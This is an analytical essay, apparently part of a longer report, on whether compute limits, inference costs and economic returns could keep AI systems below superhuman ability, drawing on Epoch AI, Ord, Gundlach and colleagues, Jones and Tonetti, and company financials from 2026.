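"Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be possible. This is about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, as large a step as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. On the corrected Chinchilla fit, it would cut the reducible error to about a fifth of GPT-4's, without any improvement in algorithms.

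Power is likely to run short first. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which drew about 27 megawatts with their cooling and other equipment. A run of 2 × 10^29 operations would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, lower-precision arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Meta's, or roughly 6 gigawatts. In 2024, US data centres used about 20 gigawatts on average, and US power stations produced an average of 477.

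To make an AI chip, a factory prints the arithmetic circuits on silicon, and another process joins them to stacks of very fast memory. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that this joining step and the supply of memory, not the supply of arithmetic circuits, limited the output of AI chips in 2025. As models grow, chips also spend more of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Genewein and colleagues warn that this could bring diminishing returns unless engineers find better connections.

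The last row of the table shows a limit that more chips can't remove. In training, each batch of text passes through the model's layers in order, then a backward pass through the layers works out how to adjust the model. The next batch has to wait for the result. Developers can put more text in each batch, but beyond a certain size, adding more barely improves the adjustments. A large enough run would therefore take too long however many chips it used. This limit is well above those set by the supply of power and chips.

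More recent figures broadly support the forecast. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* again found that existing trends could continue to 2030. It listed investor sentiment, regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown. The largest known AI data centre now has about 1.1 gigawatts of power, and according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the power of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, a single site would reach 5 gigawatts in under two years.

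But the largest runs have been growing faster than the world's supply of computing. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their use kept growing fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, they would be using all of it within about three years, and could then grow only as fast as the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025.

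Larger data centres also take longer to build. xAI finished its first Colossus cluster in 122 days, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives one to three years for a very large site, and four to five for one that Meta expects to finish in late 2029 or 2030. Investors who want to see results before paying for the next site will have to wait longer each time. A forum essay, *Slowdown After 2028*, forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after about 2027 to 2029. Such a slowdown seems likely only to spread the remaining growth over a longer period, since none of these limits sets a permanent maximum or is connected to human ability.

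### Is reinforcement learning a worse bargain?

The Chinchilla law covers only training on text prediction, which has been the largest use of training compute. Genewein and colleagues report that later stages of training, including reinforcement learning, have begun to use as much compute or more. If those stages give poorer returns, the compute needed for each gain could rise faster than the law implies.

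In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord estimates that switching from text prediction to reinforcement learning reduces the information a model can learn from in each hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000. When a model learns by predicting text, each token carries nearly 3 bits of information, assuming an average loss like Chinchilla's. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail score, the model writes a whole answer and learns only whether it succeeded. This gives it at most one bit, and less if success and failure aren't equally likely. An attempt at a long programming task may run to a million tokens and still provide no more than one bit.

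Bits are a crude measure of what a model learns, though. Most of the information in ordinary text is unpredictable detail, such as which of two synonyms a writer chose. On the corrected Chinchilla fit, only about 8% of Chinchilla's penalty was reducible. One bit confirming a difficult proof may be more useful than thousands of bits about word choice.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord also used OpenAI's charts of test scores for its reasoning models to compare the gains from more inference compute and more reinforcement learning. A hundred times more inference compute raised scores about as much as 10,000 times more compute for reinforcement learning. In an online version, *How well does RL scale*, he extends the comparison to training on text prediction. Two earlier estimates suggest that a hundredfold increase in this training compute, roughly the step from one GPT model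 to the next, improves a model as much as a thousandfold increase in inference compute. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many powers of ten as inference for the same gain, so an equal step would take about a million times more reinforcement learning compute.

Developers could afford large increases in reinforcement learning at first because they started with almost none. Using ten times as much adds only 9% to the total training budget if reinforcement learning takes 1% of it, but makes the total 5.5 times as large if it takes half. Ord therefore expected these increases to become impractical soon, and most later gains to come from letting models reason for longer, which adds to the cost of every use.

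Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on reinforcement learning are thin and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast. The first point is hard to dispute, because Ord had to read the trend from a few published charts, and the slope might differ with another training recipe.

Another objection concerns the link between Ord's two arguments. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much compute as text prediction, each further tenfold increase in compute would still bring as large a gain as before. The gains shrink only if the information per operation keeps falling during training. It probably does fall somewhat, because models write longer answers as training goes on. In the discussion that followed, Ord accepted that the shortage of information could explain only part of the poor returns.

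AI systems have improved a great deal since Ord wrote in October 2025, including on the puzzles and mathematics described in the last section. But Ord didn't claim that progress was about to stop. His estimate of the returns could still be right, because developers haven't published how much they spent on reinforcement learning or how much of the improvement came from longer reasoning.

### If budgets stop growing

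Spending on training can't grow 2.5 times a year forever, since it would eventually exceed the whole economy. After that growth stops, hardware and algorithms would keep improving, so the same yearly budget would buy more effective compute each year. The argument that cost will keep AI below superhuman ability depends on progress stopping when spending stops growing.

The next table shows how long effective compute would take to grow fiftyfold, which would halve the reducible error according to the corrected fit. It assumes that the compute a dollar buys keeps growing by a factor of 1.5 each year.

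| Yearly gain from algorithms | Budgets grow 2.5 times a year | Budgets stay flat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 years | nearly 10 years |
| 3 times | 19 months | 31 months |
| 6 times | 15 months | 21 months |
| 60 times | 9 months | 10 months |

With the middle estimates, flat budgets would slow progress by about a third. If algorithms also stopped improving, each halving would take nearly a decade, which is much closer to what the cost argument requires.

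Algorithmic progress might well slow down along with growth in compute. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, and they made the past gains while their supply of compute was growing quickly. They can also see the value of some improvements only in large runs. With a flat budget, developers would have fewer chances to find improvements, so the rates in the table may be too optimistic.

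Research also tends to get harder as a field matures. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their long-run pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. They think AI could more than make up for this, because a company with enough computers could run 18 times as many artificial researchers within hours or weeks, whereas training people takes years. But the artificial researchers would need chips both to run on and to use in their experiments, and a company whose budget had stopped growing would have to take those chips from its training runs.

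## What it costs to run a system above human level

Developers pay to train a model once and can spread that cost over every use, but running the model costs money on each task. If a superhuman system needed $1,000 of computing for work that a person does for $50, a company that could afford to build it would still have little reason to use it for that work. The cost argument could therefore hold for running superhuman systems even if it fails for training them.

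Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, so a task costs more when the model reads and writes more text. Larger models usually cost more per token because each token takes more computing. Models often do better when they write more before they answer, and developers call improving performance this way inference scaling.

### How extra computing improves an answer

The simplest method is longer reasoning. The model writes out intermediate steps, checks them and may try another approach before it answers, and the customer pays for all of it. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) reports that in tests on finding relevant documents and similar tasks, reasoning made up 28% to 81% of the cost of running the reasoning models.

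A developer can also run the model many times on the same problem. Suppose it succeeds on 10% of attempts and a program can recognise a correct answer. Ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success, 22 give 90% and 44 give 99%, so going from 90% to 99% doubles the cost. Without such a program, the developer has to pick an answer by vote or ask a model to judge, and a correct answer that appears rarely will usually lose the vote.

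Some problems are much harder than others, which makes the returns from extra attempts worse. Suppose a test has equal numbers of problems that the model solves once in 10 to 100 attempts and problems that it solves once in 100 to 1,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts then adds about the same number of solved problems.

A program can instead use the computing to search through partial answers. It generates several possible next steps, estimates which are promising and develops only those, as AlphaGo Zero did with moves. This wastes less computing than starting over each time, but the search is only as good as the estimates.

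### Equal gains for multiplied spending

When OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in 2024, it published a chart of the model's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. Epoch AI estimates from the chart that a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to about 80%. If the score rose evenly with each doubling of compute, each ten-point gain required about 2.2 times as much compute, and going from 70% to 80% added more compute than going from 20% to 70%. These figures are rough because OpenAI left the numbers off the chart's compute axis.

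In December 2024, OpenAI ran its next reasoning model, o3, on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the coloured-grid puzzles. The model scored 75.7% at the cheaper of two settings and 87.5% at the other, which used 172 times as much computing. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of the more expensive setting at about $3,000 a puzzle. Chollet, who designed the puzzles, reported that people would solve them for about $5 a puzzle.

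In 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.52 a puzzle. The cost had fallen from 600 times a person's fee to about a tenth of it, while the score had risen. But developers had more than a year to train models on this kind of puzzle, so the cost of ordinary work has probably not fallen nearly as fast.

The benefit of extra reasoning depends on the task and the model. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) tested language models that control robots. More reasoning raised the success rates of Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 14.6 and 17.2 percentage points, for about $0.90 more per attempt. *From Reasoning to Action* (2026) used a different set of robot tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate rose from 24% to 33% with more reasoning, while the cheaper GPT-6 Luna failed every attempt at every reasoning setting. In *The Embedder's Dilemma*,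 four of six models found documents at least as well with reasoning switched off, and they wrote 54% to 96% fewer tokens.

More reasoning can even lower the cost of an attempt. *OpenRUA* (2026), also on robots, reports that GPT-6 Astra wrote more at each step when set to reason harder, but the average cost of an attempt fell from $11.80 to $10.00, probably because the model needed fewer steps. Across three models, the cost of a successful attempt ranged from $11.20 to $93.30, and the model with the lowest price per token did not have the lowest cost per success.

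### Agents and wages

Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* compares the cost of agents with that of a human software engineer. It uses a METR chart that shows how the length of task an agent can complete grows with the money spent on it. For each agent, Ord divides the cost of a task by the number of hours a skilled person would need for it, which gives a figure similar to an hourly wage.

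The engineer costs about $120 an hour whether the task takes one hour or eight, but the agents become more expensive as tasks approach the limit of what they can do.

| Worker | Hourly cost on easier tasks | Hourly cost near its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Human engineer | $120 | $120 |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13 | $120 |
| o3 | $40 | $350 |

The agents' rates assume a 50% chance of success. If a customer can spot a failure at no cost and try again, each success takes two attempts on average, so finished work costs twice the rate in the table. However, METR had only estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models, and Ord suspects that their true costs were several times lower.

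Comparing a system's cost with wages also assumes that its work is as good as a person's. In a November 2026 test listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard for an employee. Work that no person can do has no comparable wage, so a buyer has to ask what the result is worth.

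### The falling price of a fixed ability

Ord's figures describe new or nearly new models, and the same ability usually costs much less a year later. Gundlach and colleagues used archived price lists and records of each model's token use on three benchmarks to estimate how fast the price of a given score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. The table shows their results for models that offered the best score for their price.

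| Benchmark | Price divided each year by | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The programming data cover only 13 price points, and the interval extends below 1, so prices there might not have fallen. On GPQA, prices fell about 31-fold a year for the highest scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

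Prices can fall because sellers accept less profit, but that can't go on forever. To separate this from technical progress, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open models, which any company can run, so they sell for little more than the cost of the computing. On GPQA, their figures imply that most of the fall came from technical progress, since better algorithms cut prices by a factor of about 3.2 a year and cheaper hardware by 1.4, while stronger competition cut them by less than 1.2.

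In a later, higher estimate, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) finds that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, since 2023 on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The method tracks the cheapest way to reach each score at each date, as Roodman and Bye (2026) explain in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. They estimate that the cost has fallen four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing and six times as fast as that of computing.

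*The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) repeats the report's most striking example. In early 2025, o3 reached 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached about the same score for $0.0004, roughly 725 times less. This example is far from typical, since at a 13-fold yearly decline the price would have fallen only about 47-fold in that time.

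The record is also short. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that the data begin in 2023 and that the longer comparisons with other technologies rely on extrapolation. The price decline has slowed, too. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekada benzeri görülmemiş ucuzlama rallisi*, a Turkish newspaper's summary of the report, gives a fall of 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter after two years, or about 75-fold and just under fivefold a year.

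Part of the saving comes from models that use fewer tokens. To solve about 27% of the problems on FrontierMath, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used about 5 million in December. The newer model's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell by less than the token count. Epoch AI calculates that it fell about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year.

According to the most careful study, the price per token, which leaves out that saving, has fallen much less. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) matched 21,024 list prices to an ability scale built from benchmark scores. For models of equal ability, the price per token fell about 40% a year, or a factor of 1.7, from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. Half of the decline came in two months when cheap new models arrived, and Zhu found no decline from January to July 2026.

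Roodman tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score, which also falls when a new model solves a problem in fewer tokens. Zhu tracks only the price per token and includes every listed model. Roodman's measure is closer to what a buyer who is free to switch models would pay to get a task done. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports an earlier fall of more than tenfold in the price per token at equal performance between April 2023 and March 2025, so the measured decline also depends on the period and method chosen.

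In August 2026, Zhu reported that the price of a completed task behaved differently from the price of a token, but withdrew this result in the November version of the paper. The token counts per task all came from a single measurement in summer 2026, which Zhu had applied to every earlier month, and the revised estimates are too uncertain to distinguish a rise from a fall. They also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Roodman's data, so they neither confirm nor contradict the 13-fold figure.

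### The rising cost of the best performance

The cost of setting a new record rose even as the price of any given score fell. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that running the best available model on their three benchmarks became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. They had only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark, so the exact rate is uncertain. The two trends are compatible. If prices fall tenfold but the next improvement takes a hundred times more computing, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

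In the following invented example, each year's best system costs five times as much to run as the previous year's best did when it was new, and the price of running a system at any existing level of ability falls to a fifth of what it was each year.

| Ability first reached in | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | $10 | $2 | $0.40 | $0.08 | $0.02 |
| Year 1 | – | $50 | $10 | $2 | $0.40 |
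| Year 2 | – | – | $250 | $50 | $10 |

Somebody who can spend $10 a task gets the second level in year 2 and the third in year 4. Ability at a fixed budget still improves, but at half the speed of the record, and the buyer falls further behind every year. In general, if prices fall by a factor f and record costs rise by a factor r each year, the fixed budget progresses at

ln f ÷ (ln f + ln r)

of the record's speed. The ranges that Gundlach and colleagues give for f and r produce values between about 36% and 68%.

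Measured directly, progress on GPQA at a fixed cost was about half as fast as progress overall, but controlling for cost made much less difference on AIME and SWE-bench Verified. An AIME score that cost $1.00 to reach cost about $0.10 three months later.

Ord is more pessimistic about agents. In METR's chart, agents that could do longer tasks also tended to cost more per hour of human work, which he considers moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If he is right, METR's time horizons partly reflect spending that few customers would match, and practical uses of agents will lag further and further behind those horizons. He acknowledges that the chart covers few models and that he compared cost with task length, not release date.

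A larger total bill for a task doesn't by itself show that the same work has become more expensive. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that models use more computing partly because they now do larger jobs, just as an engineer charges more for a week than for an hour. It argues that most recent progress probably did not depend on unsustainable spending. This objection applies to arguments based only on the size of an agent's bill, but not to the figures from Gundlach and colleagues, who kept the benchmarks the same, or from Ord, who divided by the length of the task.

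In its February 2026 reply to Ord, Epoch AI accepts that the hardest tasks can be very expensive at first but doubts that they stay expensive. Ord looked only at models that held the record when they came out, so his comparison doesn't show how much cheaper the same ability becomes later. If an agent could first rebuild the web interface of a complex economic model for $50,000, and the price then fell tenfold each year, the same job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

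One cause of falling prices is distillation, in which developers train a smaller model to give immediately the answers that a larger model reached through long reasoning. This moves the cost of that reasoning from each use to training. Epoch AI warns that these smaller models tend to be more brittle, that benchmarks probably overstate their abilities, and that models below some size may be unable to do general agent work. Prices for messy real-world work may therefore be falling more slowly than one would estimate from benchmarks.

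### Could price keep machines below us?

Human ability is a nearly fixed standard, and so is any level a stated distance above it. Once a system reaches such a level, the price of that performance should follow the falling trend, whatever happens to the cost of still better systems. The rising cost of setting new records therefore matters less to the cost argument than it may seem. The exception is a contest, where the aim is to outdo a rival who also improves. Genewein and colleagues give the example of cyber-defence, where cheaper AI leads both attackers and defenders to use more of it.

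The table shows what a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost in later years if costs fell fourfold each year, the rate Genewein and colleagues estimate, or twofold each year.

| Years from now | Fourfold yearly fall | Twofold yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 6 | $244,000 | $15.6 million |
| 8 | $15,000 | $3.9 million |
| 10 | $954 | $977,000 |

If the cost of a run halves each year, it will fall as far in ten years as it would in five if it dropped to a quarter each year. Even at the slower rate, a run that only a very large company or a government could afford today would, in ten years, cost about as much as hiring four engineers for a year at $120 an hour.

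Both columns are based on a steady rate of decline. If the slowdown reported by Yeniçağ continued, with the rate of decline shrinking by about 40% every year, prices would drop only about another 20-fold in total, and a billion-dollar workload would never cost less than about $50 million. Two figures are too few to establish such a curve, and better hardware alone has been cutting costs by a third each year. Still, the calculation shows that a fast decline in prices may leave some workloads expensive.

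Shortages could also interrupt the trend. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* forecasts that demand from agents will soon exceed the supply of computing. The best models would then become more expensive, and most people would move to smaller ones. Supply is growing too. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year before November 2026, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

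A different argument holds that falling prices would hardly help with long tasks. *Agent economics a botec on feasibility*, a rough calculation that its author has since revised, supposes that the cost of a success rises exponentially with the length of the task for an agent but only in proportion to it for a person. This follows if an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of work. With a 50% time horizon of H hours, it completes a task of t hours with probability 2^(−t/H), so it needs 2^(t/H) attempts on average. If an attempt costs c dollars for each hour of human work and a person charges w dollars, the agent is cheaper only when

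t < H × log₂(w/c).

Suppose H is 2 hours, the agent costs $12 an hour and the person costs $120. The agent is then cheaper for tasks of up to 6.6 hours. A tenfold fall in its price would raise this only to 13.3 hours, the same limit that doubling H would give. For a job of 160 hours, about a month's work, the agent would need 2^80 attempts, and no plausible fall in prices could make up for that.

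The calculation shows that reliability can matter more than price, but reliability has been improving. An agent with a horizon of 50 hours would need about nine attempts at the 160-hour job and cost slightly less than the person. Going from 2 to 50 hours takes fewer than five doublings, or about a year and a half if the horizon doubles every four months, as recent estimates suggest.

The agent also doesn't have to restart the whole job after each mistake if someone can divide the 160 hours into 80 two-hour pieces and check each one reliably. It then needs about two attempts per piece, or 160 in all, which cost $3,840 at $12 an hour, compared with $19,200 for the person. Programs and formal proofs often allow such checks, but a mistaken choice of research question may not show until the end. The exponential cost is therefore most likely to remain in the open-ended work where agents are still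 weakest.

Where a machine can check its progress, high running costs seem more likely to delay superhuman systems than to rule them out permanently. The length of the delay depends mainly on the starting price and how fast prices fall. A system that was a thousand times too expensive would become affordable in 5 years if prices fell fourfold a year, or in 10 if they halved each year. A system a million times too expensive would take 10 or 20 years. The limit would be permanent only if prices stopped falling before they reached what buyers will pay, or if superhuman work needed so many unchecked steps that the number of attempts grew faster than the price of each attempt fell. The first is possible, though prices are still falling severalfold a year on most measures of completed work. The second may be true of some kinds of research, but the mathematical results of 2026 make it unlikely to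 be true of all superhuman work.

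## Whether the returns would pay for superhuman AI

Falling prices make superhuman AI more affordable, but once human-level AI is on sale, a developer can charge more for a better system only if customers benefit from the better work.

### The break-even condition

A superhuman system pays for itself if

N × (v − c) > D.

- N is the number of times customers use the system.
- v is the extra value of each use, compared with using human-level AI.
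- c is the extra running cost of each use.
- D is the cost of development.

Suppose development costs $10 billion, and each use brings $12 of extra value for $2 of extra computing. The gain is $10 per use, so the system breaks even after a billion uses. That many uses is realistic. In November 2026, OpenAI told investors that ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). That implies almost 1.2 billion weekly users, so less than one use per person would be enough. A gain of $10 per use is harder to achieve. If the gain is only a cent, breaking even takes a trillion uses, or about 16 a week from each of those users for a year.

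The developer also keeps only part of the gain. If competition leaves it a tenth, it needs ten times as many uses to recover its costs. It has to recover them quickly, because the price of a given ability falls severalfold a year and a rival may soon offer the same thing for less.

The returns can cover the cost of superhuman ability much more easily for an AI than for a person, because an AI can be copied. Suppose it costs $500,000 to train a surgeon who performs 10,000 operations in her career, or $50 an operation. Training the next surgeon costs the same again. If somebody spent $10 billion to make one surgeon slightly better than any other, each of her operations would have to be worth an extra $1 million to recover the money. A developer that spends $10 billion on a model can spread the cost over every copy, so even a small improvement can be worth paying for.

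But human-level AI can be copied just as easily, and it may be good enough for nearly every buyer. If only one use in a thousand benefits from greater ability, then only a million out of a billion uses bring in extra money, and each must bring in an extra $10,000 to pay for the superhuman system. That is plausible for a large lawsuit or the design of a new chip, but not for a letter to a customer.

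### Who would pay for more than human ability

In a contest, a small lead can be worth a lot. If two trading firms notice the same mispriced share, the faster one takes the profit and the other gets nothing, even if it was almost as fast. Each firm would therefore pay for an advantage over the other even if both already traded far better than any human. Much of the profit comes from other traders, so the race may add little to the world's wealth, but what the firms spend on it can still cover a developer's costs.

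Security is also a contest, because an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. The economist Charles Jones warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that someone with AI that is superhuman at software engineering could do great harm by hacking the financial system or a virology laboratory. Banks and governments would have good reason to buy defences better than any human expert could provide.

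In drug discovery, the quality of a design matters because failures are expensive. Suppose a company spends $100 million to test each candidate drug in people, and one in ten works. Each success then costs $1 billion. If a superhuman AI raised the odds to one in five, each success would cost $500 million, and the savings on 20 successful drugs would pay for a $10 billion system. Nobody knows whether better design could raise the odds that far, since many drugs fail because of biology that hasn't been discovered yet.

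In a lot of other work, quality beyond a professional's adds little. An invoice, for example, only needs to be correct. PYMNTS reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra for work such as invoice processing and data entry, at half the price of two of its other models. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) describes companies that were reconsidering their AI spending and looking into cheaper models. These buyers want a lower price more than greater ability.

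Genewein and colleagues think it highly likely that the mental work today's AI can do will become a commodity that customers can buy from interchangeable suppliers. They make an exception for work that strictly requires the best models, such as work against an adversary. A commodity market seems to favour the cost argument, because most customers would be content with cheap models. But competition in such a market pushes prices down towards the cost of computing, so a developer that wants more than a thin profit has to offer something its rivals can't.

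Recent sales suggest that customers still care which model is better. OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Its next model, GPT-6.2, got a mixed reception. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an early tester who didn't recommend GPT-6.2 over Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, and reports that Google's new Neon model was gaining market share.

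This is only weak evidence of demand for AI above the human level. Current models can't yet do an employee's whole job, so customers may be paying to get closer to human ability and might not pay for further improvement once they have it.

### Weak links

Even valuable work may achieve little if it has to wait for something else. An architect who works twice as fast can't speed up a building site that is short of bricks. Economists call the step that holds up the rest a weak link. Jones and Tonetti (2026) use weak links to model how automation affects economic growth in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*

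In the model, production requires many different tasks. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, and Jones and Tonetti assume that it is below 1, which means not very easily. If all the tasks are equally important, total output is

Y = (average of Yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1)),

where Yᵢ is the output of task i. Because (σ − 1)/σ is negative, a task with unlimited output contributes zero to the average, and the scarce tasks determine the total.

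The table applies the formula to ten equally important tasks. It shows how many times larger total output becomes if AI makes the output of some tasks unlimited while the others stay the same.

| Tasks with unlimited output | Total output, elasticity 0.5 | Total output, elasticity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 times | 1.04 times |
| 5 | 2 times | 1.26 times |
| 9 | 10 times | 2.15 times |
| 10 | no limit | no limit |

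The gains are larger if people move from the automated tasks to the others. At an elasticity of 0.5, automating five of ten tasks would double total output. If the people who moved also doubled the output of the other five, the total would quadruple.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that if US businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth between 1950 and 2023, even if their machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did. The estimate is rough because it relies on asking ChatGPT which tasks companies had automated and when. But it suggests that making a machine better at a task it already does is worth much less than automating a new one.

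This helps the cost argument, because human-level AI would already do virtually all cognitive tasks, and the remaining weak links would mostly be things like clinical trials, construction and official approval. A superhuman system that only produced better plans would not speed these up. It would have to shorten the slow steps, for instance by designing drugs that need fewer trials. If it could, the weak links would make its ability more valuable, because speeding up the slowest step helps most.

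Forecasters disagree about how much weak links will slow growth. Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures and warn that their numbers may change. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern of automation, and growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the second, the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, and growth accelerates until income becomes infinite around 2060, which is impossible but indicates extremely fast growth. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that automation will come sooner and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest of the economists' scenarios. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of their disagreement to how seriously economists take weak links.

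A developer can make a profit under any of these forecasts. One percent of the world's yearly output is more than $1 trillion, so a system that barely affected economic growth could still repay $10 billion many times over.

### More code, but few more releases

Some of the best measurements of weak links so far come from software development. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

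| Stage of production | Output after adopting all three tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Most of the increase disappears before the software reaches a user, because people still have to review the code, combine it with other changes and decide what to release, and they can't do this 17 times as fast. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the AI's output and the human effort that follows it.

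Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. More new apps have come out since mid-2025, but total use of apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them, and there isn't enough data to tell which. The study also leaves out software that companies write for internal use, where AI may have helped more.

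A model that wrote code of the same quality even faster would therefore be worth little. Code so reliable that nobody had to review it would be worth much more, because review is slow. Writing such code might well take more than human ability, since even professional programmers have colleagues check their work.

### What companies spend and earn

The largest technology companies are spending as if they expect very large demand for AI. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on data centres and other long-lived assets in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720–740 billion over the full year. For 2027, the Italian news report *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (LaC News24, 2026) cites a Bank of America estimate of up to $1.16 trillion for the largest data-centre companies.

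Little of this spending is specifically a bet on superhuman AI. The same companies run search, advertising and ordinary cloud services, and they could use many of the new data centres to run models that never exceed human ability. The spending also reflects what executives hope to sell rather than what customers have bought, which revenue measures.

Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, then reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Most of it comes from customers who pay by usage. In the year to September 2026, the number of customers who had spent at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months rose from about 950 to 11,900. The five largest customers still provided about a quarter of revenue.

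The next table compares the two companies' results for the third quarter of 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth since the previous quarter | about 50% | about 47% |
| Operating loss | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |

Anthropic's operating loss was about 3% of its revenue, so revenue covered nearly all the cost of running its models and developing new ones. OpenAI's loss was larger than its revenue. The OpenAI loss in the table includes pay in company shares; by the measure the company gave investors, the loss was $10.9 billion. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, while its revenue triples to about $105 billion.

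Some of these figures are less reliable than others. OpenAI is privately held, and most of its numbers come from investor presentations and anonymous sources, with no published audit. As Forlini points out, such leaked figures often don't follow standard accounting rules. OpenAI's annualised revenue combines active subscriptions with recent use projected over a whole year. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company put this revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before.

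Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. US rules require audits of the annual accounts in such a filing but generally not of the most recent quarters, so the 2026 figures are less certain than those for earlier years. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the usual warning that no regulator has confirmed its accuracy. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026) attributes most of this loss to a rise in the value of bonds that investors can convert into shares, so the loss is a poor measure of what AI costs to develop.

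OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue figures are not directly comparable. According to the Russian-language report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), Anthropic counts all sales made through cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. Anthropic's lead in sales may therefore be smaller than it looks, but the difference in accounting can't explain the much larger gap in losses.

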